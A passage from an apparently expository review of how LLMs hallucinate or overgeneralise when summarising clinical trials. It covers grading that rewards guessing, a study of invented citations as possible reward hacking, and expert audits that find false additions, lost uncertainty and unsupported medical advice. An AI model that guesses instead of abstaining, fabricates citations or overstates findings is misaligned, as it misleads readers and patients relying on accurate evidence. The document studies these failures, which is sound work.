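A model may also write what it learned in training when the source contradicts it. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a summary that calls water odourless when the source passage states that "water has a smell". This conflict between a source and the model's training can happen even when all the sources agree with each other.

Song, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-level Factual Adaptiveness of Fine-tuning based Abstractive Summarization Models*, tested this by altering names in news articles. They would, for example, replace Daniel Radcliffe with Rupert Grint throughout an article and its reference summary. They chose names that the pretrained model already tended to predict, in some cases even when they gave it a blank document. They then calculated:

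gap = *p*(original name | original article) − *p*(new name | altered article)

A model that relied entirely on the article would give the original and replacement names nearly the same probability. For PEGASUS, a summarisation model from the same period as BART, the average gap between the two probabilities was 0.55 to 0.74 on XSum, a set of one-sentence BBC summaries, so the replacements received an average probability of at most 0.45. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references copy more from the articles, the gap was 0.24 to 0.45. The gap was generally larger when the model considered the new name unlikely.

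The altered names had less effect on the finished summaries. An automatic consistency score fell by about 2 points from its usual 33 on XSum, and by about half a point from its usual 51 on CNN/DailyMail. But one name is a small part of a summary, so many names could be wrong even when the score drops only slightly. Song and colleagues also selected names likely to cause trouble, so the gaps don't represent typical articles.

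The choice of training examples affected how much the models relied on what they had learned earlier. Removing unreliable training examples reduced the gap on XSum from 0.73 to 0.68, and adding examples with altered names reduced it to 0.13. Two other methods that improved ordinary consistency scores made little difference when names were altered. A summariser can therefore do well on a standard test, where the source mostly agrees with what the model learned earlier, and still fail when the two conflict.

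When summarising clinical trials, the equivalent risk is that a model reports a benefit for a drug with a good reputation even though new studies find none. Song and colleagues altered names rather than findings, so their experiment doesn't measure that risk.

There is some evidence that models add material from their training data when they summarise papers. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), one author checked 120 generated plain-language summaries of sections from ten papers and found hallucinated content in 22. Some of the additions were true but absent from the source text, which suggests that they came from training.

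### Rewards for guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the best-known theoretical account of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that common tests then reward models for guessing.

The first part compares writing an answer with judging whether an answer is valid. Any language model can serve as a judge if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a model trained only on valid text:

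error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of wrong judgements) − (valid answers / invalid answers) − δ

A model that can't distinguish valid answers from invalid ones must therefore also write invalid ones. The second term is small when wrong answers far outnumber valid ones. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors but would have a large δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss simply by rescaling its probabilities.

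A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The second part concerns grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would average −0.4 points and abstaining would be better. Developers choose models partly by their benchmark scores, so they may favour models that guess.

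OpenAI's companion article, also called *Why language models hallucinate*, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

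*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a later version of the paper, reports an experiment on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This safeguard reduced errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its score with a one-point penalty for errors rose from 0.02 to 0.21. When the instructions stated how much credit an abstention would earn, the safeguard improved every model's score. The experiment shows that grading by accuracy makes a useful safeguard look harmful, but it doesn't show that such grading caused the models' errors.

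Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that the transformer, the network design behind most LLMs, causes hallucination, not the training incentives. They say that a transformer always has to produce another word and that nothing inside it can detect that a statement lacks grounding. They conclude that only an external fact-checker that can force the model to abstain will eliminate hallucination. But "I don't know" is also a sequence of words, and a model can learn when to write it. The models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often when the instructions gave more credit for abstaining. Ackermann and Emanuilov may be right that incentives can't remove every error, but the large difference between OpenAI's two models makes it hard to believe that the design determines the error rate.

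A better objection is that no one has directly tested the link between grading and hallucination. Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk of the same name. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open-weight models at different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also sharply increased invention in the post-trained models, but not in the pretrained ones overall. However, Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be greatest where inventing a citation was most tempting, and it wasn't. The models may simply have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards caused the inventions is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the rewards during training.

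*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the argument works best for multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess has a positive expected score. In open-ended tasks, guessing raises the expected score only if the model has some information about the answer.

The birthday argument matters less when the abstracts are in the model's input, because the model doesn't need to recall the trial results from training. If the abstracts settle whether a sentence is valid, a good enough model could judge it correctly every time, and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. A model can still misread or miscalculate. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1, though the word was in the question. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, counted correctly. Models may make similar errors when they count trials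 or pool results, and better reasoning could reduce those errors without any change to the incentives.

The birthday argument applies more strongly when the abstracts leave out what the summary needs. If the abstracts of two trials report only "no significant difference", a model can't work out the pooled effect from them, just as it can't work out a birthday it has never seen. A grader that checks only whether the summary's effect direction matches the published review's would give credit for a lucky guess but none for "the abstracts don't report enough to tell".

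Whether grading encourages models to invent content in summaries depends on the measure. FActScore, for example, doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can raise its score by leaving out anything doubtful. Cautious statements can also be guesses, as with the 2022 systems' stock phrases about insufficient evidence.

### Copying and rephrasing

Dreyer and colleagues also measured how faithfulness changes as a summary moves away from its sources' wording. They scored abstractiveness from 0% for a summary copied word for word to nearly 100% for one that shares almost no phrases with the source. To vary it, they changed how BART chose its words, without retraining it. Each copied phrase of *L* words multiplied a candidate summary's score by:

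2^(−*L*²/*h*²)

With *h* set to 4, copying four words in a row halves the score and copying eight divides it by 16. Setting *h* to 2 penalises copying more strongly, and inverting the formula rewards it. Crowd workers judged 600 sentences for each setting. The first percentage in each cell below is abstractiveness, and the second is the share of sentences judged consistent with the source.

| Training data | Reward for copying | No adjustment | Mild penalty | Strong penalty |
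|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 10 / 95 | 18 / 91 | 44 / 87 | 71 / 77 |
| Multi-News, 800 words | 27 / 82 | 37 / 74 | 56 / 69 | 76 / 54 |
| Multi-News, 500 words | 34 / 74 | 46 / 67 | 62 / 60 | 80 / 47 |
| XSum | 75 / 52 | 81 / 45 | 84 / 44 | 88 / 41 |

More rephrasing meant more errors on every dataset. Across the settings in the table, the 800-word Multi-News model lost about 6 points of consistency for every 10 points of abstractiveness it gained, twice as much as the CNN/DailyMail model. That suggests rephrasing is riskier with several documents. But the workers saw only the nine source sentences most similar to the one they were judging, so they could have missed support spread over several articles. The penalty also forces the model away from the words it would normally choose, which may itself cause errors.

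Rephrasing explains only part of the difference in consistency between datasets. At 50% abstractiveness, the estimated consistency was 84% for the model trained on CNN/DailyMail, 69% for 800-word Multi-News and 57% for XSum. The XSum references probably contribute to this gap. Each one is the first sentence of a BBC article, and the model receives only the rest, so it learns to supply details that are missing from its input.

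ROUGE-L didn't reflect the loss of accuracy on Multi-News. With the mild penalty, the 800-word model's consistency fell by 5 points while its ROUGE-L score stayed at 45.8.

Copying more of the source text isn't a solution when a summary has to synthesise. In *OARelatedWork* (2024), an LLM judge rated 95% to 99% of the content of extractive related-work sections as true. The dataset's developers warn that these scores reflect reuse of the source text and are not evidence of better synthesis.

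### Models that were never fine-tuned on these datasets

Most researchers now give the abstracts to a general-purpose LLM with written instructions. These models have not been trained specifically to reproduce Cochrane conclusions from incomplete inputs, but the instructions can recreate the mismatch by asking for more than the inputs support. Hsu and colleagues told their models that they had "expertise in writing Cochrane review conclusions" and asked for a "Conclusion" based on abstracts or one-sentence claims. A real Cochrane conclusion often comments on the quality of the evidence, which a model may be unable to judge from that material. Asking what the abstracts report and what they leave out would be less likely to elicit invented claims.

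Fine-tuning a current LLM on the reference summaries in established datasets could even make it less faithful. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) cites findings that people often rate these references poorly for consistency and that open-weight LLMs write better summaries.

These models are still pretrained with the likelihood objective, which does not account for meaning. Post-training can partly correct for this, because a grader who scores the whole answer can give a reversed finding a very low score. Kalai and colleagues cite several post-training methods that have reduced hallucination. The benefit for summaries of trials depends on whether the graders check the findings against the sources.

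Reliance on earlier training may be a bigger problem for current LLMs than it was for BART. Wallace and colleagues searched BART's pretraining text and found none of their target summaries in it. A 2026 LLM may well have been trained on the published review, and could repeat its conclusion without using the abstracts. It would then look accurate on old reviews but could fail on a new question, or on an old one where recent trials have changed the answer.

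## What experts find when they read the summaries

Since 2020, researchers have paid doctors, medical students and other scientists to read machine-written summaries of research and mark the errors. Even the earliest summaries read well, but their conclusions were often wrong. Later models make fewer outright mistakes about single trials, but their summaries often contain broader claims about a result than the paper does, which a reader who hasn't seen the paper is unlikely to notice.

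### Fluent but wrong in 2020

Wallace and colleagues had five versions of BART each summarise the trials behind the same 100 Cochrane reviews, then hired a doctor through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, to read the 500 summaries. The doctor rated each summary's relevance and fluency before seeing the review's published conclusion, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the summary agreed with that conclusion. For each version, 93 to 98 of the 100 summaries got the top mark for relevance, and 88 to 97 got a good mark for fluency, but only 34 to 54 agreed at least moderately with the published conclusion.

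The agreement figures depend heavily on the reader. Wallace and colleagues tried out three people with medical training and rejected two, who gave high scores even to summaries that blatantly contradicted the reference. On a first set of 50 summaries, the doctor they kept agreed reasonably well with one of the paper's authors, who is also a doctor (a weighted kappa of 0.54). On a second set of 50, the kappa was only 0.04, and the author's scores were 1.62 points higher on average. The two most often disagreed when a Cochrane review reported no reliable evidence but hinted at a small benefit, and the model's summary included only the lack of evidence. Readers might score such a summary as either perfect agreement or a serious omission.

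### One trial compared with several

Shaib, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)*, tested a late-2022 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on single trials and on groups of trials. The 100 single trials were published after the model was released, so it couldn't have learned their results in training. Three people with medical training read a technical and a plain-language summary of each trial. They rated most of the summaries coherent, useful and accurate about the key results. Most mistakes were minor, and GPT-3 left details out more often than it got them wrong. The technical summaries most often omitted the number of participants, which was missing for 41 trials.

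The results were worse for groups of trials. GPT-3 summarised each abstract behind 50 Cochrane reviews separately, then combined the summaries, because many groups were too long for its input. Three other readers found that the inputs supported most of the combined summaries, but that more than half of these summaries disagreed with the Cochrane reviewers' conclusions. The summaries usually described the treatment as helpful, while the reviewers tended to be more cautious.

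The two-step procedure may be partly to blame. If GPT-3 dropped sample sizes in the first step as often as it did for the single trials, it had to combine many trials without their sample sizes. The readers also checked the final text against GPT-3's summaries of the abstracts rather than the abstracts themselves, so a mistake from the first step would have counted as supported.

In one example, GPT-3 summarised three trials of felbamate for drug-resistant epilepsy together. Two abstracts described the drug as safe and effective, and the third reported no significant reduction in seizures. GPT-3 wrote that felbamate "is an effective and safe add-on therapy" and didn't mention the third trial's main result. The Cochrane reviewers found "no reliable evidence to support the use of felbamate", partly because of flaws in the trials' methods. GPT-3 probably couldn't have detected those flaws from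 the abstracts, but its input did include the non-significant result. GPT-3 also misstated an explanation from the third trial, whose investigators suspected an effect once they allowed for patients' lower levels of another drug, carbamazepine. GPT-3 wrote that felbamate may work "when combined with lower levels of" carbamazepine.

GPT-3 could also make the evidence look more negative than it was. In a review of steroids during fertility treatment, the reviewers found insufficient evidence that they affected the outcome. GPT-3 wrote that steroids do "not provide a significant benefit", which many readers would take to mean that they don't work.

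In over 70% of GPT-3's summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences came almost word for word from the input. Copying didn't always preserve the facts. Shaib and colleagues list one pair of sentences simply as an example of close copying, but the drug's name differs between them. The source abstract reports that fetal movements fell by 49% and breathing movements by 85% after the mother received betamethasone. GPT-3 kept both figures but attributed them to dexamethasone, a related drug, and called them a "greater beneficial effect".

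### Errors in plain-language summaries

Rewriting a trial report for the public gives a model more chances to add and omit information. For *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two fifth-year medical students check 345 plain-language summaries of 115 trial abstracts. GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca (a small open model) had each summarised every abstract. The students rated how accurately each summary described the population, intervention, comparison, outcome and results, from 1 (missing) to 4 (accurate). They also marked any added information and judged whether it was true.

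| Model | Average rating | Summaries with a false addition | Change in reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 3.53 | 7.0% | 0.6 school grades harder |
| GPT-4 | 3.33 | 31.3% | 2.9 grades easier |
| Llama 2 | 3.00 | 38.3% | 2.9 grades easier |

Alpaca was the most accurate because it mostly copied and deleted text, but its summaries were no easier to read than the abstracts. The paper describes GPT-4's 31.3% as a share of its additions, but the figure matches 36 of GPT-4's 115 summaries. The students accepted true additions, such as an explanation of whiplash, so the rates would be higher under a strict definition of hallucination, which also counts true claims that the abstract doesn't support.

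Some of the false additions present a study's question as its finding. One abstract described an experiment testing whether the drug raloxifene protects the bones of diabetes-prone rats. Llama 2 wrote that raloxifene "can help prevent diabetes from causing weak bones", without mentioning rats. Other additions give advice. GPT-4 ended one summary by recommending morphine for "granny or grandpa". The trial it was summarising had found morphine injections as effective as a steroid for arthritic knees, and the trial's authors thought morphine was "possibly" the better option.

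The models described interventions and outcomes better than populations and comparisons. In a trial of dietary advice, some participants learned whether they had a gene linked to heart problems, and others received only general advice on healthy eating. GPT-4's summary left out the second group, so a reader couldn't tell what the trial compared.

Plain-language summaries can also remove uncertainty expressed in the source. Shaib and colleagues had GPT-3 summarise an abstract which said that intensive blood pressure treatment "might" increase the risk of stroke in patients who had had a procedure on their heart arteries, and warned that the confidence interval was wide. The technical summary kept "might", but the plain-language one stated as a finding that lowering these patients' blood pressure too far gave them "a higher chance of having a stroke".

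An accuracy rating doesn't show which of these errors could harm a patient, so annotators in *Evaluating large language models on medical evidence summarization* (2023) rated a summary's potential for harm separately from its factual consistency. The researchers wrote their own definitions of errors, based on descriptions of the inconsistencies, because the field had no standard terms.

### Results stated too broadly

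A summary can get every detail right and still claim too much. One trial found that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This leaves out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety that is not in the authors' conclusion.

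Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it had at least one of these features:

- It describes a whole category of people or things without saying how many, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It reports a result in the present tense. For example, one abstract said that coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them.
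- It recommends an action, as in "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients".

Two people coded the texts. A third, who didn't know which texts were summaries, coded 100 of them, and the kappas for agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. Agreement on factual accuracy is far lower in most studies, probably because recognising a verb's tense is easier than judging whether a claim is right.

The clearest results are for 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained a generalised conclusion under each of three prompts: one that simply asked for a summary, one that asked the model to work step by step, and one that told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

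| Model | Simple prompt | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

The study also included 100 abstracts from general science and psychology journals, but 88 of them already had generalised conclusions, so few were left for the models to generalise. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's summaries contained 33 more generalised conclusions than the 200 original abstracts, and 30 of those 33 were in summaries of medical abstracts.

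Newer models mostly did worse than older ones from the same company, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o. Temperature, the setting that determines how random the output is, may explain some of the differences. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7, and Peters and Chin-Yee used most of the newer models through chat websites, where they couldn't control the temperature. But they ran both Llama models at 0.7, and the number of generalised conclusions still rose from 51 with the older model to 89 with the newer one.

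Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. For Claude 3.7, that result does not show that the problem was absent. It produced 40 generalised conclusions (P = 0.064), almost the same as ChatGPT-4.5's 41 (P = 0.047), though only the latter result was significant at the 0.05 level. The case for recommending Claude 3.5 is stronger, since it had the lowest count of the newer models with every prompt.

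Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of the models tested this way, only Claude 3.5 improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may lead models to produce it, but they didn't test this. They tried only one wording, so a more specific request, such as to keep the past tense and name the population, might work.

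**The models generalised more than human experts did.** Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries that GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote of 100 full medical articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists summarise new research for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the human summaries were generalised, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 55% of the models' summaries were, which is less than three times as many. The difference is still large, but other human writers, such as press officers, might generalise more than these specialists.

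The coding records how a claim is phrased, not whether it is false. Many scientists would accept the sentence about coffee as a fair summary. Another abstract reported that a procedure for blocked leg arteries "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option". This change is much more serious, but the coding counts the two equally. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims, so the share of seriously misleading summaries must be lower than the table suggests.

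All of these summaries covered single papers, but the same overgeneralisation could be more misleading in a summary of several. In the light therapy trials, factory workers slept longer and nurses didn't. If a model reduces these results to "light therapy lengthens sleep" and "light therapy does not affect sleep", the trials appear to contradict each other, though both results might be right because they concern different people.

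### Repeating an abstract's spin

Trial authors often make disappointing results look better than they are, for instance by emphasising a secondary outcome, a practice known as spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when the trial's main result isn't statistically significant.

Yun and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, on 30 abstracts of cancer trials. Earlier researchers had rewritten each abstract without the spin. In one conclusion, they changed the description of a treatment from "at least as effective as" its comparator to "not more effective". The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10, and their ratings averaged 3.38 points higher for the abstracts with spin. In the earlier study, spin had raised human experts'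 ratings by 0.71 points, less than it raised any model's.

The models could recognise spin but were still influenced by it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 97% of the time, yet spin affected its judgements more than it affected the experts'.

The comparison slightly overstates how much tone affects the models' ratings, because the rewritten abstracts differ in more than tone. The one quoted above adds death rates and another outcome. Its conclusion is too strong, because the hazard ratio (similar to a risk ratio, but accounting for when events happen) was 0.92, with an interval of 0.74 to 1.14, which doesn't rule out a useful benefit. A careful reader could therefore reasonably rate the two versions differently, though probably not by three points.

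All 22 models also wrote plain-language summaries of both versions. Three of the models, rather than people, then rated the treatments from these summaries, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The size of the difference depended mainly on which model did the rating, not on which wrote the summary. Spin evidently survives the rewriting, but the experiment can't show how far it would mislead a patient.

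Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The effects were smaller, at 1.99 points for the abstracts and 0.8 to 1.7 for the summaries. In the original test, asking a model to judge whether an abstract contained spin before it rated the treatment reduced the effect from 3.38 to 1.14 points. They didn't test whether the same instruction would improve a summary.

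A summary that repeats an abstract's spin can still be faithful to the abstract. In a summary of several trials, though, the spin can hide disagreement between them by making a trial with no clear benefit look like another success.

### Newer models on several studies

Most recent expert evaluations use summaries of single papers, and those that cover several studies are small or use older models. Hsu and colleagues, for example, tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on reviews that covered about 25 studies on average. Experts rated the two models' factuality at 3.09 and 3.08 out of 5 when the studies were grouped into categories chosen by an LLM. Those ratings are near the middle of the scale, but the models were given only one sentence about each study, so some of the lost points may be for details missing from their input.

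A reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, can still get many numbers wrong. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1's synthesis of the evidence on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes and heart failure. The synthesis looked like a full meta-analysis, with hazard ratios, confidence intervals and subgroups, but 29.3% of its quantitative statements were inaccurate. For example, it gave identical hazard ratios for groups of patients that differed in how well their hearts pumped. On a group of cancer drugs, the model was more accurate but gave fewer figures, so judging it by error rate alone would favour leaving results out.

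*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (2026) reports a test, run in August and December 2025, of how well GPT's and Gemini's "deep research" modes synthesise evidence on peripheral T-cell lymphomas, a rare group of cancers. GPT reported 26 end points (the outcomes that trials measure) and Gemini 23, so a single mistake changes either model's error rate by about four percentage points. The researchers didn't test common cancers such as breast cancer, but they expect more hallucinations there, where a model has to weigh conflicting trials against a much larger secondary literature.

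### Types of error

The table lists the main errors that people found in these summaries, with the model that produced each example. The first row comes from the 2022 competition systems.

| Error | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Stock conclusion | "insufficient evidence to support the use" of a treatment, in most summaries | ITTC-2 |
| Swapped detail | betamethasone's effects credited to dexamethasone | GPT-3 |
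| Merged groups | the same hazard ratio for patients with different heart function | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Missing comparison | no mention of the people who got general dietary advice | GPT-4 |
| Aim reported as a result | a study of whether a drug protects bones becomes a claim that it can | Llama 2 |
| Unsupported advice | morphine for grandparents with arthritis | GPT-4 |
| Lost uncertainty | a risk that "might increase" becomes a higher risk | GPT-3 |
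| Claim too broad | 26 weeks of better blood sugar becomes "effective and safe" | Llama 3.3 |
| One study presented as the evidence | "This study suggests" becomes "The evidence suggests" | GPT-3 |
| Lack of evidence reported as no benefit | steroids in fertility treatment | GPT-3 |
| Contrary result left out | the felbamate trial with no significant reduction in seizures | GPT-3 |

Stock conclusions seem to have become rarer. Systems fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews often produced them, whereas GPT-3 tended to err in the opposite direction by reporting a benefit. GPT-3's technical summaries also contained few outright errors about single trials, but GPT-4 and Llama 2 often added false information when summarising for the public.

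GPT-4's summaries still left out details, as GPT-3's had, and overly broad claims became more common in most of the model families that Peters and Chin-Yee tested up to March 2025. Only their study was designed to measure a trend over time. Comparing error rates across the other studies can't show a trend, because they used different readers and questions.

It is harder to say whether models still draw the wrong conclusion from several trials as often as GPT-3 did. Current models can read all the abstracts at once, so they no longer need a first step that discards sample sizes. That should help with cases like felbamate, where the contrary result was in the input, but it won't when the abstracts leave out the flaws that made the reviewers cautious.

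## Experiments that change the order, number and mix of sources

Expert readers can find errors in a summary, but they can't easily tell whether the model combined the trials' results or just wrote a plausible conclusion. Researchers can test this by changing the sources and checking whether the summary changes as it should. Shuffling ten abstracts shouldn't affect the conclusion, but removing most of the trials that found a benefit should. Adding a second article about a trial already in the set may add detail, but it shouldn't make the conclusion more confident.

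### Shuffling the trials

DeYoung and colleagues ran the most direct experiments of this kind. If a summary should convey a weighted mean of its sources, what it conveys should change with their mix but not with their order, because a mean is the same in any order. They used Cochrane reviews to test 14 systems, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and smaller models they had fine-tuned. They ran similar tests on film reviews, with about 26 critics per film.

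They assessed each summary's conclusion automatically. For medicine, they used RobotReviewer, a program that predicts whether a text reports a statistically significant effect, and compared its prediction with the published meta-analysis. For films, they used a language model to score how favourable the summary was and compared the score with the share of critics who liked the film.

They put the sources for each item into 100 random orders and had the model write a summary for each. To save money, they gave GPT-4 only ten orders for each of 100 items. If *p* is the share of a review's summaries that RobotReviewer labels significant, the instability of the conclusion is its entropy:

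*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when every order leads to the same conclusion and 1 when the summaries split evenly. If 80 of the 100 orders lead to "significant", it is 0.72.

Many of the fine-tuned models gave different conclusions when the same trials appeared in a different order. GPT-4 was more consistent, and so was PlanSum, an older system for summarising opinions. But a summariser can be consistent by ignoring the trials. PlanSum's summaries matched the meta-analysis 68.3% of the time, slightly less often than a system that never reported a significant effect would have (68.6%).

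RobotReviewer's mistakes also make the summaries look less stable than they are. Reordering the sources can change a summary's wording without changing its meaning, and RobotReviewer may then label it differently. GPT-4 can also give different answers to an identical prompt, so some of the variation in its summaries may not be caused by the order of the sources.

### Removing trials until the result changes

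DeYoung and colleagues tested whether summaries follow the mix of evidence, using 139 systematic reviews whose trials conflicted. They ranked each review's trials by weighted effect and removed some so that the meta-analysis would change from significant to non-significant, or the reverse. For films with mixed reviews, they removed 10% to 100% of the positive reviews, then did the same with the negative ones.

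The film columns below give the correlation between the summary's tone and the critics' verdict. The medical columns give F1, averaged over significant and non-significant results.

| Summariser | Films, all reviews | Films, some removed | Medicine, all trials | Medicine, some removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.677 | 0.628 | 0.511 |
| PRIMERA | 0.780 | 0.756 | 0.526 | 0.533 |
| Pegasus | 0.730 | 0.706 | 0.568 | 0.452 |
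| T5-Small | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.540 | 0.560 |
| Human authors | 0.836 | – | 0.577 | – |

GPT-4 scored best on the original inputs in both fields but lost much of its advantage when the mix of sources changed. On the medical reviews, ten of the 14 systems did worse after the removals and four did slightly better. The film summaries generally changed too little. They tended to be either clearly favourable or clearly unfavourable, and only a large change in the film reviews moved them from one to the other.

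DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised the original summaries during pretraining, or that removing the most strongly worded reviews made the task harder. Memorisation would explain why GPT-4's performance fell furthest on films. Its prompt named the film, so it could have recalled how critics received it. That would help it summarise the real set of reviews but hurt its performance on an altered set. The same could happen with a well-known drug.

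The medical figures are much weaker evidence than the film figures, because RobotReviewer reached an F1 of only 0.577 on human reviewers' summaries. Only 31.4% of the meta-analyses were significant, so a coin toss would score about 0.48. GPT-4's score of 0.628 therefore doesn't show that it synthesised trials better than Cochrane's reviewers. DeYoung and colleagues think it may have scored well because its summaries opened with blunt statements about whether the treatment worked, which are easy to classify. Human reviewers hedge more. In the ibuprofen review described earlier, the meta-analysis was significant, but RobotReviewer classified the reviewers' cautious conclusion as "no significant difference".

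GPT-4's results also seem to come from a small sample. Its accuracy on the original reviews was 64.0%, which is possible with 100 reviews but not with the full set of 360. If the second test also used about 100 reviews, the fall from 64% to 53% has a standard error of about 7 points and could be partly due to chance.

Another problem is that the test treats statistical significance as the finding. In the original heart-attack example, the three trials together gave a risk ratio of 0.80, with an interval of 0.69 to 0.92. Removing trials 2 and 3 leaves the estimate unchanged but widens the interval to 0.58 to 1.09. The correct summary would change from "reduces heart attacks by about a fifth" to "may reduce them by about a fifth, but the trial was too small to tell". A model that made this change could still be marked wrong if RobotReviewer classified the second sentence as reporting an effect.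 DeYoung and colleagues accept that it is desirable for a summary to become less certain, but they count the summary as incorrect if its finding doesn't change.

The film results therefore give good evidence that the models of 2023 followed the mix of sources only loosely, while the medical results are merely consistent with that. There seems to be no published repeat of the removal test on newer models, although *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) compares later ones with published reviews. A repeat would be more informative if people, or a better classifier, judged both the direction of the effect and the certainty of the wording. (DeYoung and colleagues also tried a remedy, which a later section covers.)

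### From two documents to ten

Belem and colleagues varied the number of sources instead. They used SummHay, a collection of artificial news articles and conversations of about 750 words each. Its developers wrote lists of points and then generated documents containing them, so the correct points for any set of documents are known. Belem and colleagues drew 500 document sets of each size (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents) and asked the models for a bulleted summary of one subtopic. The models, all from 2024 or earlier, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B.

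GPT-4o mini compared the bullets with the list of correct points, and every bullet that matched nothing on the list counted as a hallucination. The "up to 75%" hallucination rate mentioned earlier is for conversations, while the rate for news was between 20% and 45%. Part of the gap comes from Belem and colleagues' decision to count partial matches as correct. A stricter rule would have changed the results by about 30 percentage points for conversations but by less than 5 for news.

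Going from two documents to ten changed the hallucination rate by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini. Recall, the share of listed points that the summary covered, fell much more. The models didn't write enough extra bullets to cover the larger number of relevant points. Adding sources in this test mainly led to omissions, which could be as harmful as hallucinations in a summary of trials, since the missing point may be the one contrary result.

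To identify the types of error, two of the paper's authors read more than 700 bullets alongside the original documents, using only sets of two documents. The table gives their results for subtopic summaries of news. The percentages are shares of each model's errors, and they add up to more than 100% because a bullet could have several faults.

| Model | Errors | Too generic or too detailed | Ignored instructions | Distorted a detail | Fabricated |
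|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31 | 52% | 39% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 62% | 53% | 22% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47 | 79% | 23% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 | 60% | 72% | 16% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 60 | 53% | 87% | 36% | 3% |

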